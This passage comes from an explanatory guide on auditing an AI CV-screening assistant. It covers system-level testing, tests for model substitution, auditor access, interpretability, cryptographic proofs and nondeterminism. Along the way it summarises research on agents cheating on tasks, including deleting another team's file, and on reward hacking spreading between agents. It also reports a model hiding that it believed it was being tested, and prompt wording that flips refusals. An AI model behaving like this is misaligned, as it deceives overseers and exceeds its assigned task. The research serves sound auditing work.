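A provider in this position takes a risk if it relies on someone else's test results, perhaps for an earlier version or another model in the same family. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, illustrates the risk. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios and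 repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over the scenarios, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These models belong to different generations, but results also vary within a generation. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose tracker entry is dated six days before Neon's, cheated in 18.6%. These figures don't measure how well a model screens CVs, but they show that the company name and the product family are poor predictors of behaviour. A provider that switches the screening assistant to a cheaper model from the same supplier therefore has to repeat the test.

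### Why good parts can make a bad whole

Testing each part separately is also not enough. Suppose 10,000 qualified people apply. The converter loses a page from 1% of their CVs, and the assistant rejects all 100 of those applicants. The language model wrongly rejects 1% of the other 9,900, which is 99 people. Each part has an error rate of 1%, but the product rejects 199 qualified applicants, or about 2%, and fails the 1% claim. If the model would have rejected the same 100 people anyway, the total could be as low as 100. The auditor can't find the actual total without running the whole product.

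This calculation assumes that each part behaves in the product as it did alone, which is doubtful when the parts are agents that work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team's manager agent divided the work into eight modules and assigned each to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message one another.

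The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made sure that no program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. The test set contained 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program that treated 27 of the cases and discharged everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

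The teams' programs missed more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two of the other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An auditor could not have predicted how a team would do on one task from the model's single-agent results or from its gap on the other task.

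Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix this when they did notice. The single agent scored 24 points higher than the team on average across the models, but only four points of the difference remained after the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation fitted the news recommender less well, since the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

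Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and ordinary tasks seldom contain two goals that rule each other out, so the gaps may be smaller elsewhere. But the results changed when one agent received more authority, even though the model, the tools and the task stayed the same, which shows that the division of work is part of the system.

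Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. If the screening assistant's provider splits the work between an agent that reads CVs, one that checks licences and one that scores applicants, the auditor should test the three together, with the shared records they will use in practice.

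### Is the supplier running the declared model?

If the complete assistant passes the auditor's test, the result applies to whichever model answered during the test, and the provider knows only what its supplier calls that model. Model substitution means serving a different model, or an altered copy, under the declared model's name. Suppliers usually do this to save money, because a smaller model is cheaper to run, as is a quantised copy, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a supplier may also redirect requests to a less busy model without intending to deceive anyone.

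Simple checks of a model's identity do not work well. Cai and colleagues asked models about their own size and quantisation and got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. They also turned off the random choice of words and compared the responses of commercial services with those of their own copies of the same models. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. The auditor therefore has to test whether two sets of responses differ by more than chance would explain.

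Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this for models with published weights. Their test has five steps:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts, ideally ones that resemble the real task.
2. For each prompt, the auditor collects ten responses from the supplier and ten from a reference copy of the declared model, using the same settings.
3. The auditor compares pairs of responses to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they contain the same character or word fragment. This count is their similarity.
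4. The auditor calculates the distance between the two sets: the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the supplier's set, minus twice the average similarity between them.
5. The auditor mixes the responses, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, many times over. If very few random divisions give a distance as large as the real one, the two sources probably differ.

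Suppose two responses from the reference copy match in 12 positions on average, two from the supplier match in 14, and a response from the reference copy matches one from the supplier in only 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations with 250 responses from the supplier, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised and watermarked copies. It always detected complete replacement by an unrelated model, but detected replacement by another Llama model only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the services served something measurably different from the weights Meta had published.

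A dishonest supplier could notice this test because the auditor sends every prompt ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each of 100 ordinary prompts only once. For every prompt, the auditor also generates 100 responses with a local copy of the declared model. The auditor then uses the local copy to score all 101 responses by how far down the copy's list of likely next words each chosen word stood. If the supplier runs the same model, its response is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Over 100 prompts, the ranks of the supplier's responses should therefore be spread evenly, which the auditor checks with a standard statistical test.

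Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to the substitute from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For copies stored with 4 bits per number, their test averaged 64% for a Llama model, 59% for a Mistral model and 39% for a Gemma model. The earlier test, with the same number of requests, averaged 63%, 50% and 21%. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit copies of the Mistral and Gemma models.

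### Honest suppliers also differ

A detected difference does not prove that a supplier cheated. When Zhu and colleagues applied the earlier test to a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, it reported a difference every time because each response was missing a space at the start. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference 21% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists more substantial choices that honest suppliers make, usually without documenting them. Suppliers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. They also exclude very unlikely words, penalise repetition, add default instructions and store the weights at different precisions. An auditor who compares a service with a single reference copy therefore risks accusing honest suppliers. But when Mei and colleagues adapted the two earlier tests to tolerate all these choices,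 on short responses neither test could detect a supplier that replaced 10% of its answers.

Their own method relies on these choices affecting all responses and occasional substitution affecting only some. The auditor sends 200 different prompts and uses a local copy of the declared model to score how surprising each response is. The auditor then finds the temperature at which the average score is zero, which removes the shift that all responses share, and counts the responses that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. Mei and colleagues had measured how high this count normally goes under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, which gave a limit of five to eight responses in 200, depending on the model and the type of request.

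With 10% of answers replaced, the detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 comparisons. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. An audit took less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. The method failed almost completely in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the declared model, Qwen, running on its developer's own platform. The detection rate for long responses there never exceeded 7%. When another company served the same release, the rate was 69% with 200 requests, so how a supplier serves a model can matter as much as which model it is.

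### Testing a closed model

All of these methods need a local copy of the declared model, so they can't be used on the closed model in the screening assistant. If the provider rents that model through a reseller, the auditor can use the official API as the reference instead. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about obscure numerical facts. A model often repeats the same wrong answer near the limit of its knowledge, while other models give different ones. The auditor keeps the questions that the official service answers consistently and measures how often its answers to them still vary. If the reseller's answers differ from the official ones significantly more often than that, the reseller is probably serving something other than the declared model.

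Fang and colleagues tested their audit on all pairings of 16 services. It detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price class as the declared model or a lower class, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. They then audited 28 services on six reseller platforms and found that seven did not match the official version. Once the questions were ready, an audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

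If the provider buys directly from the company that made the model, the auditor has no independent reference. The auditor can save responses and compare them with later ones. This may reveal a change, but it can't show that the model was ever the one declared.

### What these tests cannot catch

A test that finds no difference doesn't establish that the models are the same. Tests often miss mild quantisation, such as 8-bit, and occasional substitution. Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of responses came from an 8-bit copy, model equality testing did no better than chance. Benchmark scores are little help, because quantised copies often do nearly as well as the originals. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. A supplier that recognises the auditor's prompts can also route them to the genuine model.

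Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word, give a stronger signal. But the auditor needs the model's weights for comparison, and the supplier can withhold the log probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API returned them for the 20 most likely words at each step, and Anthropic's did not return them.

These tests also don't measure whether a difference matters. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. An alarm is a reason to repeat the test on qualified applicants, since a substitute model might reject more or fewer of them.

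### Hardware attestation

Attestation identifies the model without relying on its outputs. It uses a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that protects the program and data inside it from tampering. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key from the chip's manufacturer. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software or weights. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for the declared model, which would immediately reveal an 8-bit copy.

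The technology exists on recent Nvidia processors. When Cai and colleagues used it to run a small Llama model with 64 requests at a time, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first word rose by 16%. With one request at a time, output fell by 15%. They consider the technology the most robust defence against substitution, but suppliers have to offer it, and the auditor has to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the supplier.

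For the screening assistant, the main advantage is that a company could publish a closed model's fingerprint without publishing the model. The auditor would then know that the weights are the same as last month. But the fingerprint covers only what runs in the protected area, so a filter on another server, the provider's converter and the provider's page of instructions can all change without affecting it.

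### The configuration record

Before testing begins, the auditor should record exactly what the test will cover. For the screening assistant, the record would contain at least the following.

| Item | What to record | How the auditor can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the company that runs it, numerical precision | Attestation or output tests; otherwise only the supplier's word |
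| Settings | Temperature, word cut-offs, penalties, longest input and output | The provider's code, which shows only what it requested |
| Instructions | Full text, including anything the supplier adds | The provider's files; the supplier must disclose its own additions |
| Filters | Versions, and what happens to a blocked CV | Test files that should trigger the filter |
| Stored criteria | A copy for each employer in the test | Comparison with the employer's job description |
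| Converter, tools and scoring rule | Code versions, and what happens when a lookup fails | Reading and running the code |
| Human reviewer | Which recommendations a recruiter sees and may overrule | Interviews and records of past decisions |
| Test | Dates, inputs and every output | The auditor's own files |

The last column matters because the requested setting is not always the one in force. Mei and colleagues found several services that ignored the requested temperature. The auditor should therefore mark each entry as confirmed or as declared by someone else. Saving the model's responses to a fixed set of prompts on the day of the test is also worthwhile, because without them nobody can later check whether the model has changed.

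The provider should not change the system during the test, or the first 500 files and the last 500 may go through different systems. If the supplier does not offer a fixed version, the auditor can run the saved prompts again at the end and check whether the outputs differ.

Because each employer stores its own criteria, 200 employers would use the assistant in 200 configurations, and nobody will collect 500 qualified applicants for each. The auditor could test a sample of employers with different kinds of jobs and limit the claim to employers who enter their criteria through the provider's standard form. An employer who writes criteria as free text would then need a separate test.

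## Deciding what access the audit needs

The auditor of the screening assistant can't see inside the rented language model, so several entries in the configuration record are based only on the supplier's claims. With more access, the auditor could confirm some of these claims. But access takes time and exposes trade secrets, so it makes sense to work out first which claims need it.

### Four kinds of access

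*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the log probabilities that help to detect a substituted model. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect and run the internals, including the weights and the activations, which are the numbers the model calculates while it processes an input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on chosen examples. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor data, code, documents and internal test results that show how the company built the system and how people use it.

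Suppose the assistant rejects too many nurses. With black-box access, the auditor can measure how many it rejects. To find out whether the file converter or the language model is at fault, the auditor needs to see the text that passes between them. The auditor may need white-box access to find out what in that text lowered the score. Only the provider's files will show whether its engineers knew about the problem and released the product anyway.

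One kind of access doesn't guarantee another. An auditor with all of a model's weights may know nothing about its training data. Access can also differ between parts of a system. The assistant's provider can inspect the internals of its own converter but has only black-box access to the rented model, and an auditor it hires has the same limit unless the model's supplier agrees to give more access.

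### The case against relying on black-box access

Casper and colleagues report that, as far as the public knew in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had worked with black-box access and a few documents. They think this access is inadequate for three main reasons.

Auditors cannot test every possible input. A test can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of tests can show that there are none. Auditors therefore have to guess which inputs matter, and they can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. With white-box access, they can search more systematically by calculating gradients, which show how the output would respond to a slight change in each of the model's numbers, and using them to alter the input step by step towards a failure. Many of the resulting inputs look like gibberish that nobody would think of trying. In the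 screening assistant, such a search might find a string of characters that raises the score of any CV containing it.

Auditors can partly make up for a lack of white-box access by developing attacks on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way. The lack of access also matters less for the 1% claim, because an auditor can estimate a rate statistically without seeing the internals. It matters much more for a claim that something never happens.

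Black-box access also prevents auditors from examining components separately. If a filter blocks a model's worst outputs, the auditor sees only the outputs that get through and can't tell how much the product's safety depends on the filter.

The remaining problem is that explanations inferred from outputs are unreliable, including a language model's own account of its decision. Instead of relying on that account, an auditor might edit a CV, for example by removing a career break, and see whether the recommendation changes. But closing a two-year gap means adding two years of work, so a better score might reflect the extra experience. Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods of this kind fail to identify causes reliably.

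### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, begin with what an auditor could learn without running the system, given access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights). All three can reveal warning signs, but none determines how the finished model behaves. Two models with the same skeleton, or trained on the same data, can differ in accuracy and fairness.

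Around 2017, the ranking formula for Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally promoted emotional content. The company's own data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read the formula in 2017 might have made the company justify it, but would have needed data on the running system to find out how much misinformation users saw.

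Cen and Alur therefore conclude that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. This access also lets the provider keep its trade secrets and lets the auditor test situations that haven't occurred yet. The same test still works after the provider changes the model's design. Testing human recruiters this way would be slow, and recruiters who knew about the audit could misreport whom they would hire.

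The results of a black-box audit may not match the system's behaviour in practice, because a supplier can substitute a different model and a provider can prepare its product for the test. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they say the match is guaranteed. They themselves list protection against manipulation as future work.

Cen and Alur also show that the auditor's starting assumption affects how much access a provider will offer. A provider does best by handing over as little as possible if the auditor presumes that the system complies until the evidence proves otherwise, but has a reason to give more access if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. New York City's rules on hiring tools require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but don't specify which presumption applies. Cen and Alur argue that employers have an incentive to release very little data if compliance is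 presumed.

### Where the two papers agree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and they cite Casper and colleagues on the limits of such tests for correcting faults. Casper and colleagues consider black-box queries useful. Neither paper supports certifying a system from its documents alone.

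Casper and colleagues want more access whenever an audit calls for more scrutiny, but Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process, because a procedure that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. For New York's hiring rules, they doubt that an auditor with suitable test data needs more than black-box access, since the law concerns outcomes and its metrics are rates. The same reasoning applies to the 1% claim, but not to a claim about why the assistant rejected somebody.

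### What formal verification can prove

White-box access would be most valuable if auditors could use it to prove how a model will behave on inputs they haven't tested, as engineers can predict how a lift's brake will behave under untested loads. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

A very small network shows how this works. Suppose its input x lies between 0 and 2, and its output is

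score = 3 − 2 × max(0, x − 1)

The term max(0, x − 1) is a ReLU, a common kind of artificial neuron that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The claim is that the score never falls below 1. If x is at most 1, the ReLU gives zero and the score is 3. If x is greater than 1, the score is 5 − 2x, which falls to 1 when x reaches 2. The claim is therefore true, and checking these two cases proves it for infinitely many inputs.

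The best-known larger example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers trained 45 small networks to replace its very large table of instructions. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible instructions, from a sharp left turn to "clear of conflict". In 2017 a team led by Guy Katz presented Reluplex, a program that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that a network won't choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The program also found an input for which a network violated another property.

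Each of those networks has only 300 ReLUs, but every ReLU can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations. Reluplex rules out large groups of combinations at once, yet some of the proofs still took many hours. The team also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case the work probably grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so exact methods have been confined to small networks. Newer programs can handle much larger image classifiers, but mostly for narrow claims, such as that tiny changes to one particular photograph won't alter its label.

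Proving a claim about a language model is hard because the model has billions of weights and because the auditor has to define precisely which inputs the proof covers. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be defined as a range of distances, angles and speeds. But nobody can write a formula that picks out every CV of a qualified nurse, so even a much faster program couldn't prove the 1% claim.

Proofs can still help with the simpler parts of the product. For example, an engineer could prove that the rule for turning scores into recommendations never rejects an applicant whose score is missing. That guarantee would have protected the nurse whose CV the content filter blocked.

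### Interpretability as partial evidence

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal numbers represent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to each user's political views. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot didn't adapt its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to guess a user's politics from the chatbot's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't adapt its answers to users' politics.

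An auditor could use the same method to check whether the screening assistant takes account of an applicant's sex. Finding no trace of it in the activations would be reassuring, but a positive result would be harder to interpret, because the model can represent sex without using it in the score. A positive result also seems quite likely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that activations reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context indicates them.

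Their method translates activations into ordinary text. One model describes a set of activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the activations, but it doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, used the method in their pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They checked these findings with independent methods, and an outside auditor should do the same.

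Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its main focus from fully understanding how neural networks work to research that can improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but is having more success translating activations into text. Monitors built on such tools already run in Anthropic's products, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

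Lindsey also explains that the work has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Auditors can often read a model's written reasoning, but such black-box evidence may get weaker as models improve.

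Other researchers report similarly mixed results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering that year for more practical goals. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons can help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, but are usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most of the methods they tested for "unlearning", which developers use to make a model forget dangerous information, appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A black-box auditor who asked the model about the subject and got wrong answers could easily conclude that the knowledge was gone.

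Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers can now understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability tools. Even if he is right, an auditor would still have to work out the reason for a rejection from the meanings of individual neurons. For now, interpretability is most useful for suggesting what to test, and it can't support a finding of compliance by itself.

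### Reasons to withhold access

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. Competitors could use a leaked training method, criminals could misuse leaked weights, and the screening assistant's records contain job applicants' personal data. The law recognises these interests. Cen and Alur point out that California's privacy act doesn't require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments, and that EU data protection law requires measures to be necessary and proportionate.

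Article 74 of the AI Act, as published in 2024, gives the authorities that supervise high-risk systems full access to the documentation and to the data used for training and testing. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted other methods or found them insufficient. An authority investigating the screening assistant would therefore have to start with tests and documents.

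### On-site inspection and restricted interfaces

One solution is to let auditors examine everything on the company's premises without taking anything away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. They also point to financial auditing, where confidentiality clauses and conflict-of-interest rules bind the auditors.

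In October 2026, Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company said it couldn't publish all the relevant information because some was commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

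Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check the reasoning.

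Two weeks earlier, METR had published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) with no redactions. It was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review. An unredacted review can thus rest on much less evidence than a redacted one, so an audit report should state what access the auditor had. Neither review was an audit of legal compliance, but an authority that inspected a company's models on site would face the same tradeoff, in which seeing more means publishing less.

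Restricted interfaces are cheaper than visits. The company keeps the model on its own servers and lets the auditor run white-box analyses remotely, without copying the weights. In one version, the auditor develops the analysis on a mock model with mock data, and the company then runs it on the real ones. Deciding which results to release is difficult because some combinations of weights and activations would allow the auditor to reconstruct the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that someone should adjudicate when a company objects to a request. They consider it an unsolved problem to design an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

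### Cryptographic proofs about a hidden model

An auditor can use cryptography to verify which model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights. The supplier publishes a commitment, a piece of data that ties the supplier to specific weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the supplier then generates a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the auditor checks the proof.

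Until recently, this took too much computation to be practical for large models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) described the best such methods as thousands of times slower than running the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a much faster prototype developed with researchers at several universities and companies.

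Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, or word fragment. Generating proofs took about 72 times as much processor time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Preparing the commitment took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The system handled about 110 tokens per second on one Nvidia H100 processor. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

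The proofs take too much computation for everyday use, but the amount is acceptable for an audit. For 1,000 test CVs of 1,024 tokens each, one processor could generate all the proofs in under three hours, and the auditor could check them in about five. Checking proofs, unlike testing the model's outputs, doesn't require a reference copy of the closed model. The auditor could collect proofs during the test, and employers could later request a few for real applications and check them against the same commitment.

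FlashProve is still a prototype, and its developers don't guarantee that the published protocol, its formal version and the running code match exactly. A proof, like a hardware fingerprint of the model, doesn't cover the provider's own code. It also shows only which model answered, not whether the answer was lawful.

### The least access for each claim

The table lists the minimum access an auditor needs to usefully test some typical claims. The last column shows what the auditor would still have to establish if an authority or a customer needed stronger evidence.

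| Claim | Least access | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly rejects at most 1% of qualified applicants | Black-box, with files from people whom recruiters judged qualified | Whether the test files and the tested system match those in real use |
| The assistant selects men and women at similar rates | Records of past recommendations and applicants' sex, or black-box with suitable test files | Why the rates differ, if they do |
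| Scanned CVs don't raise the rate of wrong rejections | Black-box | Kinds of damage that the auditor didn't try |
| The converter passes on every page of a CV | Grey-box: the text that the converter sends to the model | Rare file types |
| An applicant's sex doesn't influence the score | Black-box, by changing names and other clues; white-box for stronger evidence | Clues that the auditor overlooked; whether the model uses what it represents |
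| The training data suit the system's purpose | Outside-the-box: the data and records of how the developer collected them | How the data affected the finished model |
| The provider identified and managed the risks | Outside-the-box: documents, internal tests and interviews | Whether the measures work, which needs separate tests |
| Recruiters can overrule the assistant, and do | Outside-the-box: records of decisions, and observation at the employer | Whether recruiters behave differently when observed |
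| The model in use is the one the auditor tested | Attestation or cryptographic proofs; output tests give weaker evidence | Changes to other parts of the product |
| A component never produces a prohibited output | White-box, with a formal proof | Everything outside the stated range of inputs; infeasible for large language models |

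## Testing a system that gives different answers to the same question

Because the assistant's answers can vary from run to run, an auditor who tests the 1% claim twice with the same files will probably count a different number of rejections each time. The auditor can still measure the error rate, but has to plan the test around this variation. The variation also affects how fairly the assistant treats individual applicants.

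### Why the answers vary

Answers vary partly because the software picks each token by a weighted random draw. Suppose the assistant rejects applicants who score below 60, and the model assigns a nurse's CV a 55% probability of scoring 62 and a 45% probability of scoring 58. The assistant then rejects her in about 45% of runs.

Developers can turn off the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time. The nurse should then always score 62, but in practice outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a large Qwen model at temperature 0 received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for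 the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

The same question can get different answers because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds the numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the system outputs, and the rest of the text follows from that token. The auditor's result therefore depends partly on how many other customers are using the server.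 Thinking Machines Lab found that the same calculation in the same batch gives exactly the same result, so the cause is not the unpredictable order in which a processor's cores finish their work, as many engineers had thought.

Close decisions vary most. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four small models on Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured how much each token's probability changed between runs. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. This effect is therefore more likely to change the result for the nurse with the 55% chance than for an applicant whom the model would almost certainly pass.

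### How much the answers vary

*LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) measured repeatability on three financial tasks: answering questions about company filings, summarising client information and writing database queries. Five models were tested at two temperatures, with 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature (480 in all), and two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. On the questions about filings at temperature 0, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters gave identical answers every time. The share of identical answers was 75% for Llama 3.3 70B, 56% for Mistral Medium and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B. Database queries varied less, and four of the five models gave identical outputs in every run even at a temperature of 0.2.

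Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent and that regulated financial work should use small ones. Their evidence is weak. A model that gives identical answers in all sixteen runs could still have a true consistency of only 81%, and the confidence interval for GPT-OSS-120B's consistency runs from 3.5% to 36%. More importantly, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters, almost twice as many as GPT-OSS-120B has, after replacing the calculations that depend on batch size. The way a company serves a model therefore seems to matter more than the model's size.

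Differences in wording matter less to an auditor than differences in decisions. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports how often models switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request over five runs. Depending on the model, this happened with 5% to 12% of requests at temperature 0 and 12% to 24% at temperature 1. Some of these apparent switches were errors by the automated judge that classified the answers. The models refused most requests every time and switched mainly on borderline ones.

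### Small changes of wording

To measure prompt sensitivity, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, took 160 dangerous requests from a safety test and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only the instructions and formatting around the request. They sent all the versions to 11 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and collected 35,200 responses. Whether one model explained how to smuggle cocaine or refused depended on how the prompt began.

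For most of the models, the safety score under the best wording was at least five percentage points higher than under the worst. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was as large as 20 points. The share of requests for which a model changed its behaviour must be at least as large as the gap in its average scores, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

A gap of five points could be mostly chance. If the result for one request in ten were a coin toss, the highest and lowest of 20 scores on 160 requests would typically differ by almost five points even if the wording had no effect. But chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 20 points. Stanovsky and colleagues also compared scores in pairs. In the median case, 11 of 45 comparisons were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about two.

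They conclude that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all, and should instead require human oversight and audits of real outputs for high-risk uses. Their results show that a score from one wording is a poor basis for approving a system, but an auditor could also address this by testing many wordings, as they did.

### The standard error of an average

When the auditor reports that the assistant rejected 1% of qualified applicants, the margin of error depends on the number of applications and the number of runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the standard formula:

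variance of the average = B / N + W / (N × R)

Here N is the number of test items and R the number of runs per item. B is the variance between items, which is large if some applicants are much more likely to be rejected than others. W is the variance within items, which is large if the same applicant often gets different recommendations. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is the square root of the whole expression.

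For a yes-or-no result, B and W add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the failure rate. At a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. With 1,000 applications and one run each, the standard error is √(0.0099 / 1,000) = 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so a measured rate of 1% is compatible with true rates from roughly 0.4% to 1.6%.

Now suppose that half the variance lies between applicants, so that B and W are both 0.00495. Ten runs of each application reduce W's contribution to a tenth but leave B's unchanged:

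√(0.00495 / 1,000 + 0.00495 / 10,000) = 0.0023

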